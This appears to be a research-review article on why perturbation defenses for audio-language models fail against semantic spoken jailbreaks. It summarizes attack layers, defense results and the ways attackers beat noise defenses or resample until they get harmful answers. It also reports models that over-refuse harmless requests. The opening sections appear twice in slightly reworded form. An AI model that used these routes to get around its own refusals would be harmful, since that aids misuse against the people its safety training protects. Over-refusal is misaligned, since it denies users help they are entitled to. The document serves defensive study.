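# Why semantic spoken jailbreaks bypass perturbation-based audio defenses

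## How a spoken request reaches a model's refusal

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as input and answers in text or speech. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer one anyway. An attacker can add a perturbation, a small engineered change to the waveform that doesn't alter the words a human listener hears. In a semantic spoken jailbreak, the attacker instead speaks clearly, hides nothing in the audio, and relies on the content or framing of the request to get the model to comply.

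A perturbation-based defense tries to cancel, resist or detect engineered changes to the audio. Some defenses add noise to the recording to try to drown out these changes. Others use adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs that an attack has made as damaging as possible within a set limit. Even when such a defense works as intended, the model may still comply if someone rephrases the same harmful request in clean speech. Where the refusal comes from in the system helps explain why.

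### From waveform to answer

In the usual design, a spoken request, such as one for help with bank fraud, passes through three components, which *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the acoustic encoder, the alignment projector and the language-model backbone. The encoder turns the waveform into vectors, the projector maps those vectors into the language model's vector space, and the language model produces the answer.

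Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, write the steps out for Qwen2.5-Omni, a widely used open model from Alibaba. (They worked from its technical report and released code, since many developers publish little about how they train such models.) The recording arrives as a long list of amplitude values. A feature extractor converts the list into a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has in each frequency band during each short slice of time. The encoder and projector turn the grid into a sequence of vectors $A$, each $d$ numbers long. Any written text that comes with the recording takes a shorter route: the system looks up one vector for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one, and these vectors $T$ are also $d$ numbers long. Because the lengths match, both can stand in a single sequence $M = (T, A)$. The language model then generates its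 answer $y$ one token at a time:

$$p(y \mid M) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, M)$$

Each factor is the probability of the next token, given the tokens so far and everything in $M$. The model generates a refusal the same way as any other $y$, so it refuses the fraud request only if the vectors in $M$ make refusing words likely.

Refusals are likely mostly because of training the language model had before it could take speech as input. Developers commonly start from a finished text model and attach a speech front end to it. In the procedure Chen and colleagues describe, developers first adjust the encoder and projector, typically keeping the language model fixed, so that speech lands in regions of the vector space that the text model already handles well. They then unfreeze the language model and train everything together on mixed data.

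In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) studied refusal in models built this way. One of them, Audio Flamingo 3, connects an encoder from the Whisper speech-recognition family to a two-layer projector and then to Qwen2.5-7B, a text model with 28 layers. Before the researchers fine-tuned it, Audio Flamingo 3 refused 480 of 520 harmful spoken requests, and Qwen2.5-Omni refused 519. Roh and colleagues attribute these refusals to safety training on text, with no audio-specific safety training to reinforce it, and they expected the refusals to be fragile. They then fine-tuned three models on harmless spoken questions and answers. In the worst case, the share of unsafe answers from Kimi-Audio, the third model, rose from 4.62 percent to 87.12 percent.

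The encoders stayed frozen throughout, so the same recording gave the same encoder output before and after. Roh and colleagues therefore attribute the whole loss of refusals to the language model. They computed a refusal direction, here the average internal vector for requests the model refused minus the average for requests it answered. In Audio Flamingo 3, the signal along this direction collapsed in layers 20 to 26, close to the end of the network. They interpret this as the model still recognizing harmful content but no longer refusing it. The average for answered requests rests on only 40 cases for Audio Flamingo 3 and a single case for Qwen2.5-Omni, so the evidence is limited for the first model and very weak for the second. Even without the refusal direction, the results with frozen encoders show that a model can lose most of its refusals while its audio encoder works exactly as before.

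Refusal also carries over only partly from text to speech. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared text and audio inputs on two models. Switching from text to audio caused a relative loss of safety of about 31 percent for Qwen2-Audio and 22 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal.

### Cascaded and end-to-end systems

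The older way to build a voice assistant is a cascade. A speech recognition program transcribes the recording, a text-only language model answers the transcript, and a third program may read the answer aloud. *ChipChat* (2025), which describes a low-latency cascade, lists the usual complaints that transcription discards how the speaker sounded and that early mistakes compound in later stages. If the fraud request comes once in a calm voice and once in an angry one, and the transcripts match, the language model gets the same input both times.

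An end-to-end system passes vectors straight to the language model without making a transcript. Aloufi and colleagues divide these systems into audio-text multimodal models, in which text remains central to following instructions, and audio-native models, which reason over speech with little reliance on text. Both of the models they tested are audio-text models. Some end-to-end systems cut speech into discrete units resembling text tokens, and others keep continuous vectors. Luo and colleagues see a trade-off between the two, because discrete units may drop acoustic cues that matter for safety, while continuous vectors preserve those cues but give an attacker more to exploit.

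It is unclear how much the architecture matters in practice. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compares each of three open end-to-end models, example by example, with a cascade built on the same language model. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Ultravox and its cascade reached a kappa of 0.93 on sorting news by topic, and when both got an item wrong, they chose the same wrong label 96 percent of the time. Qwen2-Audio diverged more from its cascade, with kappa falling to 0.54 on judging whether a sentence was positive or negative.

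Billa also erased directions from the internal vectors of two of the models. Erasing the directions that predict the words reduced accuracy to almost nothing on every task, while erasing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's score on the news task by only 4 points. Pitch and energy were still recoverable from the last layers, but erasing them lowered the emotion recognition score by just 3 points for Ultravox and 18 for Qwen2-Audio. I would not rely on the Qwen2-Audio figure, since random erasure lowered its score on that task even more.

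## How a spoken request reaches a model's refusal

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as input and answers in text or speech. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer one anyway. An attacker can do this by adding a perturbation, a small engineered change to the waveform that leaves the words unchanged to a human listener. In a semantic spoken jailbreak, the attacker instead uses clear speech without a hidden signal, and the content or framing of the request leads the model to comply.

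A perturbation-based defense tries to cancel, resist or detect the engineered change. Some researchers add noise to the recording to try to drown out the perturbation. Others use adversarial training, in which they train the model on inputs that an attack has made as damaging as possible within a set limit. Even when such a defense works as intended, the model may still comply if somebody rephrases the harmful request in clean speech. Where in the system the refusal comes from helps explain why.

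### From waveform to answer

In the usual design, a spoken request, such as one for help with bank fraud, passes through three components. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls them the acoustic encoder, the alignment projector and the language-model backbone. The encoder turns the waveform into vectors, the projector maps those vectors into the language model's vector space, and the language model produces the answer.

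Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, write the steps out for Qwen2.5-Omni, a widely used open model from Alibaba. (They worked from its technical report and released code, since many developers publish little about how they train such models.) The recording arrives as a long list of amplitude values. A feature extractor converts the list into a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has in each frequency band during each short slice of time. The encoder and projector turn the grid into a sequence of vectors $A$, each $d$ numbers long. Any written text that comes with the recording takes a shorter route: the system looks up one vector for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one, and these vectors $T$ are also $d$ numbers long. Because the lengths match, both can stand in a single sequence $M = (T, A)$. The language model then generates its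 answer $y$ one token at a time:

$$p(y \mid M) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, M)$$

Each factor is the probability of the next token, given the tokens so far and everything in $M$. A refusal is one possible $y$ and has no separate term in this formula, so the model refuses the fraud request only if the vectors in $M$ make refusing words likely.

A speech model's tendency to refuse comes mostly from training the language model received before it was adapted to speech. Developers commonly start with a finished text model and attach a speech front end. In the procedure Chen and colleagues describe, developers first train the encoder and projector, typically with the language model frozen, so that speech maps to regions of the vector space that the text model already handles well. They then unfreeze the language model and train all the components together on mixed data.

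In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) studied what happens to refusal in models built this way. One of them, Audio Flamingo 3, connects an encoder from the Whisper speech recognition family to a two-layer projector and then to Qwen2.5-7B, a text model with 28 layers. Before fine-tuning, it refused 480 of 520 harmful spoken requests, and Qwen2.5-Omni refused 519. The researchers attribute these refusals to safety training on text, with no audio-specific safety training to reinforce it, and they expected the refusals to be fragile. They then fine-tuned three models on harmless spoken questions and answers. In the worst case, the share of unsafe answers from Kimi-Audio, the third model, rose from 4.62 percent to 87.12 percent.

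The encoders stayed frozen throughout, so the same recording gave the same encoder output before and after. Roh and colleagues therefore attribute the whole loss of refusals to the language model. They computed a refusal direction, here the average internal vector for requests the model refused minus the average for requests it answered. In Audio Flamingo 3, the signal along this direction collapsed in layers 20 to 26, near the end of the network. They interpret this to mean that the model still recognizes harmful content but has stopped refusing it. The evidence is weak for Qwen2.5-Omni, where the average for answered requests rests on a single case, and stronger but still limited for Audio Flamingo 3, where it rests on 40. Even without the refusal direction, the frozen encoders show that a model can lose most of its refusals with no change in how its audio encoder works.

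Refusal also carries over only partly from text to speech. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared text and audio inputs on two models. It found that moving from text to audio reduced safety by about 31 percent for Qwen2-Audio and 22 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, in relative terms.

### Cascaded and end-to-end systems

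The older way to build a voice assistant is a cascade. A speech recognition program transcribes the recording, a text-only language model answers the transcript, and a third program may read the answer aloud. *ChipChat* (2025), which describes a low-latency cascade, lists the usual complaints that transcription discards how the speaker sounded and that early errors grow in later stages. If someone speaks the fraud request once calmly and once angrily, and the transcripts match, the language model gets the same input both times.

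An end-to-end system skips the transcript and passes vectors directly to the language model, as in the chain above. Aloufi and colleagues distinguish audio-text multimodal models, in which text typically remains central to following instructions, from audio-native models, which reason over speech with little reliance on text. Both of the models they tested are audio-text. Some end-to-end systems cut speech into discrete units resembling text tokens, and others keep continuous vectors. According to Luo and colleagues, discrete units may drop acoustic cues that matter for safety, while continuous vectors preserve those cues but give an attacker more to exploit.

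The practical effect of the architecture is less clear than the diagrams suggest. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared each of three open end-to-end models, example by example, with a cascade built on the same language model. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Ultravox and its cascade reached 0.93 on sorting news by topic, and when both got an item wrong, they chose the same wrong label 96 percent of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, with kappa falling to 0.54 on judging whether a sentence was positive or negative.

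In two of the models, Billa also erased the directions in the internal vectors that predict the words. This reduced accuracy to almost zero on every task, while erasing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on the news task by only 4 points. Pitch and energy were still clearly detectable in the last layers, yet erasing them lowered Ultravox's emotion recognition score by just 3 points. The same erasure lowered Qwen2-Audio's score by 18 points, but this result deserves little weight because random erasure lowered it even more.

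These were ordinary classification tasks, not harmful requests, so they bear on jailbreaks only indirectly. Still, the results suggest that the words of a request reach the language model in much the same form whether or not the system produces a transcript first, and that the voice's influence varies by model. Chen and colleagues treat the cascade as the limiting case. Once the system converts speech to text, a jailbreak that works in writing also works aloud, provided the transcription is accurate.

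### Four places where an attack can act

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang et al., 2026) sorts attacks by where they intervene in this chain. Its four layers are semantic (the wording), acoustic (the delivery), signal, and embedding (the internal vectors).

| Layer | What the attacker changes | Effect on the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Wording (semantic) | The request itself: its phrasing, a story around it, harmless material beside it | Changes |
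| Delivery (acoustic) | Accent, emotion, age, gender, speaking style; in some studies the language | Stays the same, unless the language changes |
| Signal | The waveform, through optimized perturbations or ordinary audio processing | Usually stays the same |
| Internal vectors (embedding) | Speech tokens or encoder output | Depends on the method |

The signal layer includes perturbations tuned against a particular model, but also reverberation, compression and background music, which are untuned and easy to hear. Adversarial training and added noise mainly address the tuned perturbations.

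Emotion and choice of language fall between wording and signal. Feng and colleagues classify both as delivery, because both test whether the same intent, or nearly the same, meets with different safety behavior when the speech differs. That grouping is reasonable for comparing attacks, but emotion and language affect defenses differently. An angry reading of the fraud request has the same words as a calm one, but the two waveforms differ by far more than any perturbation would produce, so a defense that guarantees good behavior within a small distance of the calm recording does not cover the angry one. A filter that checks only the transcript cannot distinguish the two readings, and in a cascade the anger is lost before the language model receives anything. Translation changes the transcript but keeps the meaning, so it survives a cascade, and a filter can catch it only if the filter works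 in the second language. A result about emotional speech therefore does not settle anything about multilingual speech.

### What the measures count

Most of the experiments report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive an unsafe answer under an attack. In the notation of Feng and colleagues, with $n$ harmful requests, $\tilde{x}_i$ the attacked version of request $i$ and $M_\theta$ the model,

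$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(\tilde{x}_i, M_\theta(\tilde{x}_i))$$

where $E$ is 1 if a judge finds the answer unsafe and 0 otherwise. The benign refusal rate has the same form: it averages, over harmless requests, a score of 1 for each refusal and 0 for each answer. One needs both, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero. Something close to this occurs in practice. MOSS-Audio-4B-Instruct had one of the lowest attack success rates among the ten models that Feng and colleagues tested, and it refused 56 percent of harmless requests with no defense in place.

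The judge is usually another language model, and its instructions strongly affect which answers count as unsafe. Feng and colleagues told theirs to count an answer as unsafe if it gives concrete harmful help, even with warnings, and as safe if it stays vague or merely educational. The judge's labels agreed well with those of four graduate students (kappa of 0.858 for unsafe answers and 0.813 for benign refusals), though how to classify borderline answers remains a matter of policy. Some attacks produce many versions of one request and count a success if any version gets through, so their success rates are not directly comparable with those of a single attempt.

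A model can also fail to refuse without doing any harm, so Aloufi and colleagues graded answers on four levels: an explicit refusal, a harmless answer that is not a refusal, risky content with warnings, and plainly unsafe content. They counted the last two as attack successes. They tested 100 harmful requests in each of 14 categories, all spoken in a single neutral voice with no further attack applied.

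| Model and requests | Refused (%) | Harmless answer (%) | Unsafe answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal, all categories | 50.0 | 39.6 | 9.9 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, controversial topics | 10.1 | 87.6 | 1.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, financial crime | 79.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio, all categories | 46.2 | 41.9 | 11.4 |

Phi-4-Multimodal fails on half of these requests if a failure is a missing refusal, but on one in ten if it is an unsafe answer. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. The model fails to refuse far more often on controversial topics than on financial crime (90 percent against 21), but it gives unsafe answers far less often (about 1 percent against 10). Toxicity, which Aloufi and colleagues score separately, measures abusive language, so a polite answer can be dangerous without being toxic.

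Aloufi and colleagues also exclude every request that the model evidently misunderstood. This correction would be small for text but can matter a great deal for audio, because a model that mishears the fraud request may give an irrelevant reply, which a judge who looks only at the reply will score as safe. Noise and perturbations both make mishearing more likely, so a drop in attack success rate on altered speech may mean that the model has learned to refuse, or only that it no longer understood the request.

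## What adversarial training against perturbed speech achieves

*Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* (Alexos, Peri and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial training that teaches a speech model to refuse a harmful request even when the recording contains a perturbation. The researchers believe this is the first use of adversarial training to protect speech models from jailbreaks.

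### The training procedure

The textbook objective for adversarial training nests one optimization inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y) \right]$$

Here $x$ is a recording, $y$ is the correct answer, $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $\delta$ is a perturbation from the permitted set $S$. The loss $L$ is large when the model's answer is far from $y$. The inner maximization finds the perturbation that makes the loss largest, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss.

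A jailbreak attacker needs more than a wrong answer, because a garbled reply is no use to them. They need the model to agree. Alexos and colleagues therefore give each harmful request two target answers, one that agrees to help ($y_{\text{aff}}$) and one that refuses ($y_{\text{ref}}$):

$$\delta^*(x) = \arg\min_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{aff}})$$

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_{\text{ref}})} \left[ L(f_\theta(x+\delta^*(x)),\, y_{\text{ref}}) \right]$$

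If the request is for help with bank fraud, $\delta^*$ is the change to the recording that makes the model most likely to agree, and the training pushes the model to refuse the recording that contains it. Strictly speaking this is no longer a single min-max problem, since attacker and defender optimize different losses. (The equation in the paper has the agreeing answer in both places, which would train the model to comply. The algorithm printed alongside it matches the version above.)

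The training recomputes $\delta^*$ against the current weights, so the model can't simply memorize one set of perturbations. Defenders usually cap the size of a perturbation. Alexos and colleagues set no cap because the perturbations stayed faint without one; the speech was more than 100,000 times as powerful. In their experiments, the amount of optimization limits the attacker instead.

A model trained only on harmful requests could learn to refuse everything. To avoid this, the researchers alternated two kinds of epoch (one pass through a dataset), for a total of 100 epochs. Adversarial epochs trained the model to refuse perturbed harmful requests, and ordinary epochs trained it to answer harmless spoken questions helpfully.

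The harmful training set had about 6,600 recordings, or 4 hours of speech, and the harmless set had 160,000 recordings, or 150 hours. Text-to-speech programs produced every recording. The researchers held back 66 harmful requests for testing. Each of their models joined a 24-layer audio encoder to a FLAN-T5 language model with either 800 million or 3 billion parameters. Both language models are much smaller than the 7-billion-parameter text model inside Audio Flamingo 3.

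### How much safer the models became

The researchers compared three versions of the larger model. The first was trained only to answer spoken questions. The second also had ordinary safety tuning. The third had adversarial training, which used the same harmful recordings and refusals as the safety tuning but added perturbations. The attacker had full access to each version's weights and built new perturbations against it. The safety rate is the share of harmful requests that did not get an unsafe answer, or 100 percent minus the attack success rate.

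| Training of the larger model | Safety rate, no attack (%) | Safety rate, weakest attack (%) | Safety rate, strongest attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering only | 59.1 | 41.5 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary safety tuning | 97.0 | 81.2 | 48.5 |
| Adversarial training | 100.0 | 93.9 | 71.2 |

Adversarial training lowered the success rate of the strongest attack to 28.8 percent, from 51.5 percent with ordinary safety tuning. That is a substantial improvement, though ordinary safety tuning had already produced a larger one. Attacks that succeeded against the adversarially trained model needed only slightly more optimization steps, an average of 19 instead of 17.

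Even with the best version of adversarial training, the strongest attack still succeeded against the smaller model about two times in three. The model's safety rate under that attack was 33.3 percent, compared with 7.6 percent with ordinary safety tuning. Alexos and colleagues report a relative improvement of 45 to 300 percent across their results, and the upper end comes from this model's very low starting point.

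The results depended heavily on the amount of harmless speech in the training data. After adversarial training, the larger model's safety rate was 18.2 percent with 25 hours of harmless speech and 60.6 percent with 50. The 25-hour result was well below what ordinary safety tuning had achieved with 150 hours, so adversarial training can do worse than the simpler method if the data mix is wrong. The smaller model did best with 50 hours and got worse with 150, which the researchers thought might be due to overfitting. They compared the mixes on the same 66 requests used for the headline result, so the best figures are probably slightly too high.

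The test set is so small that each request moves the safety rate by 1.5 percentage points, and the gap between 48.5 and 71.2 percent is only 15 requests. Treating the requests as independent gives 95 percent confidence intervals of about 37 to 60 percent for ordinary safety tuning and about 59 to 81 percent for adversarial training. Adversarial training probably does improve safety, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

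A bigger problem is that the language model used to judge the answers was unreliable. When four people labeled 100 question-and-answer pairs, the judge had flagged only 65 percent of the answers they called unsafe. If it missed 35 percent of unsafe answers from both tuned versions and raised no false alarms, the true safety rates would be about 21 percent for ordinary safety tuning and 56 percent for adversarial training. The same correction can't be right for the untuned model, because it would imply more unsafe answers than there were requests. Alexos and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because the same judge graded every model. This is reasonable only if the judge misses a similar share of unsafe answers from each model, and 100 labels are too few to establish that.

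They also report a relevance rate, the share of answers related to the question. The rate was 86 percent after adversarial training and 83 percent after ordinary safety tuning, so the extra safety doesn't seem to come from the model mishearing questions. Half of the training epochs rewarded helpful answers, which should have limited needless refusals, but the published results don't include the benign refusal rate needed to check this.

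All of the test requests were plainly worded harmful questions, with or without a perturbation. None used role-play, persuasion or a mixture of languages. The 71.2 percent figure therefore measures how often the model resists a perturbation added to an openly harmful request, and does not show how well it resists semantic spoken jailbreaks.

### Training the whole model or only the encoder

Alexos and colleagues compute the loss on the model's final answer, with a refusal as the target. This makes theirs a whole-model method, even though they updated only low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights). Because the training pairs harmful content with refusals, it could in principle also make the model more likely to refuse a reworded request, but that would be an effect of safety tuning, and their experiments don't test it.

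An encoder-only method leaves the language model alone. It trains the audio encoder so that a perturbed recording gives nearly the same vectors as the clean one. The approach comes from work on images. *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced a method called FARE, which fine-tunes the image encoder CLIP without labels. Its objective can take this form:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} \lVert g_\phi(x+\delta) - g_0(x) \rVert^2 \right]$$

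Here $g_0$ is the original encoder and $g_\phi$ is the encoder being trained. The formula doesn't include answers or refusals, so the method needs no harmful requests. A developer can put the new encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest. According to *Robust CLIP*, the new encoder protected the image-and-text model LLaVA against imperceptible targeted attacks and gave some robustness to jailbreaks.

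The closest equivalent for speech is Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*. They trained three widely used speech encoders, then attached a simple classifier for each of four tasks. FARE stabilizes only the encoder's last layer, but speech tasks often use a mixture of layers, so they stabilized every layer. An extra term in the objective kept the vectors for clean speech close to their original values.

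Their reasoning rests on a simple condition. Let $z(x)$ be the vector that the classifier reads and $m(x)$ its distance to the nearest decision boundary. The classifier's decision cannot change if

$$\lVert z(x+\delta) - z(x) \rVert < m(x)$$

A defender can therefore reduce how far a perturbation moves the vector or increase the vector's distance from the boundary. Either way, meeting the condition preserves the classifier's decision on the clean recording, even if that decision is wrong.

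The table gives results for the Wav2Vec2 Large encoder, with perturbations about a thousandth as powerful as the speech. For comparison, Mousavi and colleagues also trained the whole model separately for each task, using attacks on that task.

| Adversarial training | Keyword accuracy under attack (%) | Intent accuracy under attack (%) | Speaker accuracy under attack (%) | Emotion accuracy under attack (%) |
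|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Encoder only, last layer (FARE-style) | 39.7 | 36.8 | 16.0 | 9.7 |
| Encoder only, all layers | 62.2 | 61.0 | 34.8 | 26.5 |
| Whole model, one task at a time | 82.9 | 77.5 | 53.0 | 38.7 |

Encoder-only training recovered much of the lost accuracy without any attack examples from the task itself. Moving the classifier's boundaries further from the clean examples added another 4 points on average across the three encoders. Whole-model training still did better on every task, but in most cases it reduced accuracy on clean speech slightly more, and developers have to repeat it for each new task.

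Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, apply a related idea to speech tokenizers, the front ends that turn speech into discrete units. They first train a tokenizer called ROSETok on noisy recordings, with the clean audio and its vectors from a Whisper encoder as the targets. They then fine-tune it on 2,000 recordings with engineered perturbations. The second stage matters because random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. In their tests on the speech encoder HuBERT, engineered perturbations pushed the word error rate to 193 percent, while random noise of the same energy left it below 10 percent. (The rate can exceed 100 percent because extra words count as errors.)

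There appears to be no published test of encoder-only adversarial training against spoken jailbreaks. Mousavi and colleagues measured classification accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues defended against an attacker who wants a wrong transcription. Feng and colleagues' survey of audio jailbreaks lists only one defense that uses adversarial training on perturbed audio, and that method, by Alexos and colleagues, trains the whole model.

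Adversarial training on perturbed speech might well help when the attack is a perturbation and the model already refuses the clean request. The classification results make that plausible, but they don't show how much it would help. A language model chooses each word in turn, so its refusal doesn't depend on one fixed boundary like the one in the condition above. Even if the training fully succeeded, the language model would only receive the same vectors for the perturbed recording as for the clean one, which doesn't help when the clean recording is itself the jailbreak.

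### Adding noise to the recording

A year before the adversarial training experiments, several of the same Amazon researchers thought the method required too much computation for language models. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) instead added random noise to every incoming recording. They assumed that an audio encoder tolerates random noise, since ordinary recordings contain plenty of it, and that the noise would mask the fine detail a perturbation depends on.

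The researchers tested added noise as a defense on 180 harmful questions that 15 people read aloud, counting only recordings that each model had handled safely before the attack. They counted an answer as a jailbreak only if it was unsafe and relevant, so that garbled but alarming replies wouldn't inflate the result. Without a defense, the attack success rate was between 90 and 94 percent on four models. With added noise, it was at most 8.1 percent, even at the faintest level they tried, where the noise had about a millionth of the speech's power. The perturbations were fainter still, so very little noise disrupted them.

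On 100 harmless questions, the noise defense lowered the share of helpful answers by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model and the noise level. The worst case was a fall from 42 to 30 percent, which is too large to call minimal, as Peri and colleagues do. Noise can also cause jailbreaks by itself. On SpeechGPT, an older public model, about a fifth of the recordings that had been safe produced a jailbreak within three tries when the researchers added random noise without an attack.

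The results also depended on the attacker not expecting the noise. When Peri and colleagues let the attacker account for the defense, the attack success rate on one model rose from 2.5 percent to 68.2 percent. The stronger attack needed much louder perturbations, with about a tenth of the speech's power. A listener would be more likely to notice these, but often nobody is listening to what an automated assistant hears. Peri and colleagues also limited how long the attack could run, and they expect that a more persistent attacker could do better.

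### Patching the model's activations

*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) intervenes inside the model while it runs. The researchers hypothesize that a perturbation works mainly through a limited number of neurons that are unusually sensitive to noise. A neuron here is one unit in a layer of the encoder or the language model, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input.

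Activation patching targets the sensitive neurons, those whose activations differ most between clean and perturbed versions of the same request, for example the top 5 or 10 percent. It replaces their activations on the perturbed recording with those from the clean one, and the rest of the model runs as usual. A real system would not have the clean recording, so it would have to use a denoised copy.

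The table compares this with simpler defenses on Qwen2-Audio. Another language model scored answer quality from 1 to 10 on ordinary audio questions, and the word error rate is for clean read speech.

| Defense | Attacks stopped (%) | Answer quality (1–10) | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 6.77 | 2.64 |
| Added noise, lowest level | 97.6 | 5.96 | 7.25 |
| Denoising | 99.2 | 6.28 | 3.40 |
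| Patching 10% of encoder neurons | 99.9 | 6.41 | 2.86 |
| Patching 10% of language-model neurons | 98.5 | 6.83 | 3.54 |

By these figures, every defense stops nearly all the attacks, but only patching the language model does so without lowering answer quality. Noise seems to lower quality more here than in the earlier Amazon experiments, but the two teams measured noise levels on different scales, so the difference may come partly from louder noise.

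A more serious limitation of the patching results is that each row combines results from two different set-ups. Djanibekov and colleagues patched with activations from the original clean recording to measure how many attacks the defense stopped, but used a denoised copy to measure answer quality and word error rate. They did this to separate the effect of patching from the effect of the denoiser. A working system would have only the denoised copy. Since denoising alone stopped 99.2 percent of attacks, such a system might also do well, but the table doesn't show whether it would.

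The scoring was also lenient, because a program searched each answer for set phrases of agreement or refusal and could count a meaningless answer as a successful defense. Djanibekov and colleagues acknowledge this, so they checked answer quality separately. They also note that the method triples the computation needed for each answer, and that denoising adds more.

They argue that patching holds up against a highly capable attacker, because the attacker in their test had full access to the model. But that attacker built the perturbations against the undefended model and didn't try to get around the patching. Added noise had also looked nearly perfect on this easier kind of test. The adversarially trained model faced perturbations made specifically for it, so its attack success rate of 28.8 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for patching, doesn't necessarily make it the weaker defense.

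Patching and added noise also depend on the model refusing the clean request. In Djanibekov and colleagues' tests, clean recordings of the harmful requests never produced a jailbreak on either model, so restoring the clean activations also restored a refusal. Peri and colleagues likewise began with recordings that their models had handled safely. When a semantic spoken jailbreak succeeds, the model has complied with unperturbed speech, so these defenses have no refusal to restore.

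## Why a perfectly robust encoder still passes on a harmful request

Existing defenses against perturbations are imperfect, but even a perfect one would not stop semantic spoken jailbreaks. Suppose a developer builds an audio encoder that gives exactly the same output for a recording and for every permitted perturbation of it. An attacker then gains nothing by adding a perturbation, but a request that works in clean speech still works.

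### What the perfect encoder guarantees

Let $g$ stand for the encoder and projector together, $x$ for a clean recording and $S$ for the set of permitted perturbations. The encoder is perfectly robust at $x$ if

$$g(x+\delta) = g(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \in S$$

The language model reads only these vectors and any written text $T$ that comes with the recording. If the vectors are identical, every possible answer $y$ has the same probability as before:

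$$p(y \mid T,\, g(x+\delta)) = p(y \mid T,\, g(x))$$

With a perfectly robust encoder, the expected attack success rate, averaged over a set of harmful requests, is the same for perturbed recordings as for clean ones. Robustness prevents permitted perturbations from raising the rate, but it doesn't lower the rate for clean recordings.

If the model refuses a plain request for help with bank fraud, a perfectly robust encoder preserves that refusal under every permitted perturbation. But if someone wraps the request in a story and the model answers, the clean recording is already the attack, and the encoder preserves the harmful answer too.

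The FARE method trains a robust image encoder whose output on a clean image becomes the same as the original encoder's as the training loss approaches zero. According to *Robust CLIP*, this makes the new encoder easy to swap in. It also means that an unperturbed request that got a harmful answer before the swap still gets one afterwards.

The guarantee also covers only one attempt at a time. A model whose output is partly random may refuse a recording once and answer it the next time. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, put 350 harmful questions to Qwen2-Audio in clear synthetic speech, five times each. The model gave a harmful answer in 28 percent of attempts, but 57 percent of the questions got at least one harmful answer. Even with a perfect encoder, an attacker could replay the clean recording and might eventually get a harmful answer.

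### The clean recording sets the floor

How much a perfectly robust encoder would help depends on how often the model already complies with harmful requests in clean speech. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured attack success rates on 520 harmful requests, with and without perturbations. On Qwen2-Audio, the rate was 0.8 percent for clean recordings and 76.7 percent for perturbed ones, so a perfectly robust encoder would prevent nearly all the successful attacks. On LLaMA-Omni, it would only lower the rate from 61 percent to the 41 percent measured for clean recordings.

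These floors depend on the test as well as the model. Qwen2-Audio's clean rate was 0.8 percent here and 28 percent per attempt in the experiment by Yang, Qu and colleagues, who used different questions, a different judge and more random sampling of answers. In five tries per question, they found that four open models from 2023 and 2024 gave at least one harmful answer to an average of 69 percent of the spoken questions, compared with under 2 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For a semantic spoken jailbreak, the floor is the attack's own success rate, so the expected improvement from a perfectly robust encoder is zero.

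No published study has tested robust encoders against spoken jailbreaks, so the nearest evidence comes from images. *Robust CLIP* tested the image-and-text model LLaVA with 40 harmful written prompts, each paired with an image. The table shows how many prompts got a harmful answer with the original encoder, with FARE, and with TeCoA, an older method that trains on labeled images.

| Image perturbation, relative to the limit used in training | Original encoder | TeCoA encoder | FARE encoder |
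|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 4 times the limit | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 8 times the limit | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 16 times the limit | 36 | 23 | 23 |

With perturbations up to eight times the training limit, the robust encoders kept the number of harmful answers close to the number with clean images, but never appreciably below it. This fits the argument well, since an image encoder doesn't process the written prompt and so could not have removed the harmful request in it. The test covers only 40 prompts and one attack, and *Robust CLIP* acknowledges that the test may overestimate robustness.

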